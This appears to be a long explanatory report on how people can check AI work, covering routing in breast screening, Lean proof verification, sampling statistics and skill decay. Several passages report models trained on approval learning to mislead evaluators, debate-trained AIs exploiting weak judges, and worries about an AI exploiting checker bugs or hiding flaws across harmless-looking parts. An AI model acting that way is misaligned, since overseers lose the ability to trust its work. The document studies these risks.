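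Evaluators also have trouble combining an AI's judgement with their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, so they took agreement between the two as stronger evidence than it was. Having information about the patient that the AI lacked did improve their performance. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a person or the AI, rather than both.

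### Sending only uncertain cases to people

Most of the help described so far takes extra time. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, each judgement took about 11 minutes, and debate produced a gain of seven percentage points. The ICLR system produced its feedback in about a minute, for roughly 50 cents per review, but reviewers who revised their reviews wrote 80 more words on average. Authors then sent slightly longer replies, which the reviewers had to read. Such help may be worthwhile, but it does not let the same people evaluate more work.

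Routing can save time because people judge only the cases where the AI is unsure. Jain and colleagues accepted the assistant's confident verdicts and gave people the other 280 of 1,918 sentences (15%). Several people rated each of these without help, and the researchers took the most common answer. This raised accuracy across all the sentences from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%. When people had the search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%.

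Some of that last gain probably came from practice, because the people given evidence took part later and many could have done the task before. In the final round, routing without any evidence reached 90.3%.

Routing leaves the AI's confident mistakes unchecked. The reported figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the sentences it kept. In the best version, people were wrong on only about 43 of theirs, so about three-quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences nobody had checked. Giving people more help with the uncertain cases would not catch those errors. To find out how often the AI was wrong about the confident cases, an organisation would have to send people some of them too, perhaps chosen at random.

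The best evidence that routing works in practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, an AI scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

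*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to the two methods. The table combines these results with the detection and workload figures from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| Measure | Two radiologists | With AI |
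|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Hit rate | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 100% | 56% |

The higher hit rate with no more false alarms corresponds to an increase in d′ from about 2.8 to 3.0. The reduction in workload is a separate, larger gain. With 44% less reading per woman, the same radiologists could screen about 1.8 times as many women. That added capacity would not quite keep up with a doubling in the number of scans.

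The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving in time. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening, and that reduction could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to cause symptoms for years, so finding them would raise the detection rate without preventing much harm in the short term. The European panel is more optimistic, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Either way, the trial gives good evidence that radiologists could read far less without missing substantially more cancers.

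MASAI seems to conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that AI predictions do not help radiologists on average. One possible explanation is that MASAI used the AI to decide how much human attention each scan received, as well as to advise the people reading it. The trial does not show how much each use contributed, or how well the radiologists would read without the AI after years of relying on it.

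Breast screening is well suited to routing because health services can eventually find out which cancers the system missed, and can check the AI's scores against thousands of past cases. A company that uses an AI to decide which code changes need a human reviewer would first have to measure how often the changes the AI rates as safe are faulty.

### Answers that persuade without being right

AI developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people are likely to rate highly. If evaluators cannot tell right answers from convincing wrong ones, this training can teach the model to produce convincing answers whether or not they are right.

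In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long stories. They reported that training had unintentionally made the model better at convincing people that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks themselves.

The evidence is weaker than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that, in about 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The automatic judge that rewarded the model's answers did not see the story, so it could reward an answer for sounding plausible but not for being right.

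Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model, which they asked to reason before answering. This time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the shortened stories, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They repeated neither the tests with human evaluators nor the programming experiment, where the training had also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

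They agree that training on approval can reward misleading answers, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' ratings. Their results suggest that the danger depends on how well the judge can check the work. If the judge can recognise the right answer, a model that is able to find it is likely to be rewarded for giving it, but a judge who lacks the information or time to recognise it may reward a persuasive wrong answer just as much.

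Training AIs through debate may reduce this problem, but the evidence is recent and mixed. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and others in which debating before a weaker AI judge made AIs more accurate in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found in another 2026 study that models trained through debate exploited flaws in their reward less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback.

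## Reducing what a person has to check

Training and AI advice can make people better at evaluating work. Evaluation capacity can also grow without any change in people's skill if machines or statistical methods do part of the checking. How much they can do depends on how precisely someone can specify what counts as correct, which mathematicians can often do better than anyone else.

### What a computer checks in a proof

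In a machine-checked proof, every step appears in a formal language, so a computer can confirm that it follows from earlier steps and the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians. A referee may skip steps that look easy to fill in, but Lean's checking program, the kernel, goes through every step.

Translating a proof into a formal language used to take far longer than refereeing it. Formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with access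 to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people still have to check that the statement is what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That version is false, so nobody could prove it, but a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous.

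Checking a statement includes checking the definition of every term in it. Human experts have reviewed the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, but some statements need many more. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 additional lines. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause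 lasting damage.

Sometimes the formal statement is not the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who heard that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

Lean also checks only the formal proof, which may differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) report such a mismatch between the two versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The mismatch does not undermine the formally proved theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse a step from the written proof has to check that step separately.

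Finally, people have to check the axioms. Lean lets authors add their own, so a file could assume the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and most proofs need only three standard ones.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read it.

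The statement is much shorter. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces it from Mathlib. According to the statement, the real part of the input is 1/2 wherever the zeta function equals zero, apart from the known exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the input 1, where the function has no ordinary value. The project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) produced a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, so Alpöge and Claude could not have chosen a version that was easier to prove.

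Lean's users and developers certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for their confidence:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement.
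- Several checking programs had accepted the proof.

In one of the most thorough checks, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all the files compiled, that the theorems relied only on the three standard axioms, and that both Lean's kernel and a separate checker called nanoda accepted the proof. Sutherland got the same results, and the fastest checker took just over three minutes. Both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run their checks. This would be a weakness if theirs were the only checks, but other people also ran the checking programs, which are public.

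On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein had checked it by the next day. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted the original was far longer than it needed to be.

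People use several checkers as a precaution against bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a mistake in its kernel. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a slightly out-of-date copy of nanoda accepted it too, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) was sceptical of relying on extra checkers and knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed.

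By November, Claude had written a better safeguard, a checker called con-leche, and a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, closely supervised the work. This guarantee holds if standard set theory is consistent and the software used to build and run con-leche has no relevant bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a worry that AI systems might exploit a bug when they can't find a proof, but he had not seen one do so without being asked.

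### Tests and specifications for software

Most programmers check software with tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Tests are easy to repeat, but they cover only a tiny share of possible inputs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

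Programs can therefore pass all their tests and still fail when someone does something unexpected. The program in Braz and colleagues' experiment that wrongly accepted negative numbers would have passed any test that used only positive ones. Similarly, nobody could trigger the bug in Lean's kernel without bypassing the part of Lean that normally catches that kind of mistake before it reaches the kernel.

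A formal specification is an exact description of what a program must do for every input. Programmers can prove that the program meets it, and a computer can check the proof. Amazon uses this approach for Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers write a model of the software in Lean, prove that the model has certain security properties, and then test whether the real software behaves the same way. The proofs cover every input to the model, but engineers still rely on testing to check that the real software matches it.

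A program can also meet its specification and be useless. Con-leche's specification says only that it never accepts a false theorem, so a checker that rejected everything would meet it too. The copy of con-leche that came with Lean met this specification, but when Sutherland tried it, it could not process the Riemann proof because the proof contained one type of definition that it did not support. A newer copy worked.

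People therefore have to check that the specification includes everything that matters. A payment program might be proven never to create or lose money, yet send it to the wrong customer because nobody specified who should receive it.

### Checking a random sample

When a machine can't do the check, people can examine a random sample. If a checker finds no faults in 300 random items, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. This is because if 1% of items were faulty, the chance of finding no faults would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it would be lower if more were faulty. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of items examined gives nearly the same upper limit on the fault rate as the full calculation.

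For large batches, the sample size needed does not depend on batch size. Checking 300 code changes at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, whether an AI system has written 10,000 changes or a million. But a 1% fault rate would mean 100 faulty changes in the smaller batch and 10,000 in the larger one.

The calculation assumes that the checker notices every fault in the sample. The table shows how much a clean sample proves when the checker misses some.

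| Items checked, none found faulty | Checker catches every fault | Checker catches 80% | Checker catches a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | below 3.0% | below 3.7% | below 8.9% |
| 300 | below 1.0% | below 1.2% | below 3.0% |
| 1,000 | below 0.3% | below 0.4% | below 0.9% |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% | below 0.12% | below 0.3% |

The last column is not too pessimistic. Reviewers in several experiments found only about a third of planted errors, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. An evaluator with a false-alarm rate of 10% would also flag about 30 items in a sample of 300 sound ones, and someone would have to recheck each one before declaring the sample clean.

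The sample also has to be random. If the producer can predict which items people will check, it can take more care over those. The result applies only to the batch that people sampled, so they need a new sample when a company switches AI models.

Even a perfect checker who looked only at a random sample would probably miss a rare but disastrous fault. If one code change in 10,000 lets attackers into a bank's systems, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the bank would have to check about 30,000 changes, which would take 10,000 hours at 20 minutes each. The bank would do better to check every change to its most sensitive code and sample the rest, though this works only if it knows where the dangerous faults could be.

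### Splitting work into parts

People can also divide a large project so that each evaluator judges only a small part. This works very well in Lean because each theorem states exactly what it assumes and what it establishes, and the kernel checks that every later use fits. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, pengowray reports that two files contain the whole claim and prove it by citing theorems from the other 175,185 files.

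In most other work, the parts fit together less precisely. One part of a program might output prices in dollars while another reads them as cents. Each could pass review on its own, but together they would charge customers the wrong amount. An AI system made a similar mistake in the physics problem where it combined three correct numbers in the wrong way.

Small errors also add up. If reviewers leave a fault in 1% of parts, a project with 100 parts has a 37% chance of having no faults, assuming faults occur independently. Those 100 parts form 4,950 pairs, and any pair might interact badly. Nobody can review every combination, so someone who understands the whole design has to decide which ones matter. Running the complete system can expose ordinary mismatches, but it may not reveal a flaw that an AI system has deliberately spread across several harmless-looking parts.

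### Correct but not understood

Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they are still working out why. Alpöge did not release a paper explaining the proof. Rubinstein has used AI to write a 265-page guide, but as of 22 November its argument still depended on 13 hypotheses it did not fully prove.

Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark. In a declaration that Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they wrote that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem usually contained new ideas, which other mathematicians studied, simplified and eventually taught to students. The medallists feared that large numbers of true-or-false answers, produced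 without understanding, could replace this process.

Evaluators need to understand the mathematics to do the part of the check that Lean doesn't do. Someone who knows nothing about finite groups can't tell whether 5,600 lines of definitions describe them correctly.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something counts as a proof only if it gives people insight. This is mainly a dispute about what to call the result, since the hypothesis is true whether or not the argument gives anyone insight.

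There is also a good case for relying on certified results. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than anyone can absorb. If people can build on that, they can build on a proof that a computer has checked completely. Hales likewise values mathematics above all for its reliability. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Gowers accepts much of the declaration but objects to making understanding everyone's main goal, because some mathematicians care most about solving problems.

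For someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true, a certified proof is better evidence than the usual referee's report. Many earlier theorems assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's proof also establishes for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Those that assume it only for this family now hold without the assumption, whether or not their authors have read the new proof. A certificate is less useful to someone who wants to extend the method or decide which problem to work on next.

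### Which work machines can check

The table ranks kinds of technical work roughly by how much of the check a machine can do, from most to least.

| Kind of work | What a machine can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of a statement already in a vetted library | Every step | That it is the right statement and uses only accepted axioms |
| Formal proof that needs new definitions | Every step | Sometimes thousands of lines of definitions |
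| Software with a formal specification | Whether the program, or a model of it, meets the specification | Whether the specification covers everything that matters |
| Ordinary software | Whether it passes its tests | Untested cases, security and whether it does what users need |
| Data analysis and experiments | Calculations, and whether the code gives the same results again | Whether the data and methods support the conclusions |
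| Research plans and forecasts | Very little | Almost everything |

Work can move up this list, for example when a programmer writes a specification that gives the computer more to check. AI has also made formal proofs much easier to produce, so projects that once took years of human work may become routine. But this helps only when people can say exactly what they want. Nobody has yet formally defined what would make a much more capable AI system safe, so people still have to judge most of the research on that question.

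## How working with AI affects the ability to check it

The checks that machines cannot do still depend on human skill, which people have mostly built and kept by doing the work themselves. In *Ironies of automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the routine work that keeps people skilled, yet people must still step in when something unusual happens.

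A beginner who always works with AI may never learn to check its work, and an expert who stops working unaided may slowly lose that ability.

### Learning a skill with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how programmers learn to use Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a Python program do several things at once. None of the 52 participants had used Trio before, though more than half had been programming for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks. Half were given access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind the tasks.

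Programmers with the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The assistant did not make its users significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is much of a reviewer's job. Programmers without AI had more practice at finding errors because they made more mistakes. They typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI.

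Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
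| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| No assistant | 26 | 23 | 67% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, slightly more than the group without AI. The 12 in the next three rows averaged about 33%. Those who had the assistant write everything finished three and a half minutes sooner than the group without AI. Typing the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to scores.

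These groups are very small, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious programmers may have asked more questions and would probably have done well anyway. The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants had no reason to remember the library afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with AI agents that need less human involvement than a chatbot.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, avoided self-selection by assigning students different tools. Nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutoring version that gave hints but not answers, or without AI. On the practice problems, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the tutor did 127% better.

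When the students later took a test without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised alone. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the tutored students did no better than those who had practised alone. The tutor prevented the harm, but the tutored students' much better practice results did not mean they had learned more.

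Learners may not notice that they are learning less. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students who had used the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as the others. By contrast, the programmers with AI in Shen and Tamkin's study reported learning less, and some wished they had paid more attention to how the library worked.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews trials with 1,222 participants in which people who had used AI did 0.42 standard deviations worse when they later had to work alone. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. But the same review describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that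 gain lasted at least a week. The gain went mainly to people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

AI can also teach people at work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant. During outages of the assistant, they worked faster than they had before they started using it. Suggestions that a worker reads and uses many times a day may act as examples of how to do the job well.

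Learning seems to depend on whether people use AI to understand the work or to avoid it. Most of the evidence for this compares people who chose how to use AI, so the Turkish trial, which assigned the tools, is especially useful. But it tested schoolchildren on exercises with known answers, and nobody has followed new programmers or scientists for the years it takes them to become reliable evaluators.

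### How skills fade without practice

Psychologists studied skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, long before generative AI. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which found that people lose mental skills and skills that require accuracy faster than physical ones. Judging a proof or a program is mental work that requires accuracy, so it is probably among the skills that fade faster. A later review of safety-critical jobs found that how well people retain a skill also depends on their initial training, the task's complexity and whether they get refresher practice.

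Airline pilots are a useful example because the autopilot does much of their flying. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested pilots in a simulator and found that those who relied on automation had kept their ability to handle the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires. This fits Arthur's findings. Pilots and their employers could easily mistake skill at the controls for complete readiness.

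Long experience does not seem to be enough to protect manual skills. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 randomly chosen airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Pilots who enjoy flying by hand may practice more and be better at it to begin with, so the study can't show exactly how much the practice helped.

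### Whether doctors lose skill after using AI

The best-known evidence that AI weakens experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Health services judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using AI to highlight possible growths. The AI was on for some days and off for others, so the study could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had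 each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study could not rule out other causes of the drop. Patients in the second period were somewhat different, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The centres also became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas.

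Some of the change could also be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate fell most, by about 12 percentage points, at the centre where it was initially highest, at 39.7%. It fell much less at the two centres that began at around 22%.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, a higher share than without AI in the same months but lower than before AI was introduced. In an earlier randomised trial, the same system had raised detection by about a fifth. If it worked equally well in Poland, either the doctors' own detection had fallen even when they had its help, or there were fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse at detection.

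Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is little time to forget something learned over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who expect help may become less motivated and less focused. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they used this kind of AI. A doctor might quickly drop a habit of waiting for the machine, but lost knowledge would take longer to rebuild.

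The study prompted several letters to the journal. In one, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who search less carefully for growths may be putting the effort into other parts of the examination, such as making sure they see the whole bowel. They considered this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive result.

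A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

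| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI. They also seemed to do better after it was removed than before they had it, but this difference almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination. The three doctors with the lowest initial detection rates did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations after the AI was removed, which pushed up the group's average. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth could plausibly have changed by anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. This range excludes the Polish study's best estimate, a 31% fall, but not a smaller fall.

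The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. The AI had also not helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian study also did not count growths smaller than 5 mm, and the Polish doctors may have been missing mainly small ones, since they found as many advanced adenomas as before.

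Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after they began using it. An editorial about that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called it "a reassuring signal". But doctors can improve a great deal in three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

Together, these studies make it plausible that experts become less alert when they switch between working with and without AI, but they do not show that experts permanently lose skill. The studies cover a few years at most, and the doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves during that time, so they gave up far less practice than an engineer who stops writing code altogether.

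### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan show that an organisation could let its people's skills decline even after weighing the costs correctly. In their model, people and an automated checker work together to catch errors. The checker is unavailable 20% of the time on average. Keeping people skilled costs money, partly because practice means doing by hand what a machine could do faster. Without practice or training, people lose 15% of their skill each period. The organisation knows all this and bears the full cost of every missed error.

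The model assumes that people and the checker contribute separate evidence, which it adds together using d′, the measure of how well someone distinguishes flawed work from sound work:

combined d′² = people's d′² + checker's d′²

The better the checker, the fewer additional errors people's skill helps catch. Suppose training raises people's unaided hit rate from 21.5% to 50%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The same training raises the combined hit rate from 53% to 72% if they work with a checker that has a d′ of 1.5, but only from 99.3% to 99.6% if the checker has a d′ of 4. An organisation with the second checker has much less reason to pay for the training.

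Gan and Gan modelled how much practice and training three otherwise identical organisations would choose, and what would happen when the checker failed after working for a long time. The percentages below come from simulations with parameters chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation.

| Quality of the checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
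|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Improving the checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works, but lowers detection from 75.0% to 21.5% when the checker first fails. People with no specialised training would catch 12.6%. The organisation with the best checker starts retraining immediately, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

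The best checker is still worth having in this model. Over the long run, the organisation that uses it misses 8.8% of all errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst checker. During outages, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. A hospital or power station might care more about performance during outages. If the organisation with the best checker had to be able to catch at least half of all errors at any moment, its total costs would rise by about 15%.

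Organisations often bear only part of the harm they cause, which makes the problem worse. In the model, if an organisation with the middle checker bears only 30% of the harm, it catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes another model where even an AI that never fails can reduce productivity in the long run, if the loss of workers' skill outweighs the immediate benefit of the AI's help.

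Gan and Gan's result depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. Some tools instead make experts more valuable, for example by producing warnings that only an expert can interpret. An organisation with such a tool might invest more in its people. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed. If it stopped catching some kind of error and nobody noticed, nobody would start retraining.

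### How much skill to hold in reserve

In the simulation, new training begins to help after one period. Real evaluators can take years to train, so an organisation that waits for an outage before training anyone has to manage in the meantime with the people it has. Gan and Gan give a formula for the skill it needs at the start:

starting skill = required skill ÷ q^(L − 1)

Here q is the share of skill that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training starts to help. In their example, the required skill is 1, q is 0.9 and L is 4. An organisation that starts with exactly 1 has enough for the first period, but then falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three. To have enough in all four, it needs to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372.

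The formula measures skill as the part of d′² that comes from training, so 37% more skill does not mean a 37% higher hit rate. With the same false-alarm rate and untrained ability as in the simulation, a team that must always catch at least 80% of errors would need to catch about 89% when the outage began. A team that started at 80% would catch 69% by the fourth period.

The necessary reserve grows quickly as training takes longer. If each period were a year and new evaluators took ten years to train, as many scientists do, the team would need 2.6 times the required skill and would have to catch about 99% of errors at the start. The 10% loss per period is an assumption, and real rates probably vary a lot between tasks.

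An organisation can manage with less if trainees are about to qualify, if it can hire experts quickly, or if checking by hand during the outage restores people's skill. It can also postpone decisions or flag more work for a second look. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would mean dealing with four times as many false alarms, but the organisation with the best checker would catch 50.6% of errors when the checker first failed, instead of 21.5%.

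### Practice rules, tests and unaided work

In some industries, regulators require a minimum amount of practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified emergencies, using a simulator where necessary. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

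Nobody seems to have tested how much skill these minimums preserve. The link between recent practice and pilots' performance suggests the minimums help, but does not show whether three landings are enough. Landings may also do little for the thinking skills that Casner found more likely to fade. The reactor rules are more complete because they combine regular work with tests and rare emergencies. A similar rule for code reviewers might require them to review some changes each month without AI, take a yearly test, and work under supervision if they failed.

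Recommendations are less useful when nobody records whether people follow them. In 2013, after an increase in manual handling errors, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so, and had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation stayed proficient without it.

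Doctors have proposed similar measures for medical AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI turned off, and measuring performance separately with and without it. The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that unaided work alone is enough. After AI was introduced, the doctors there still did almost half of their examinations without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. Practice sessions may need to include feedback on what the doctor missed, which ordinary examinations rarely provide. Simulators can provide this feedback, and a 2011 review that Gan and Gan cite found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training.

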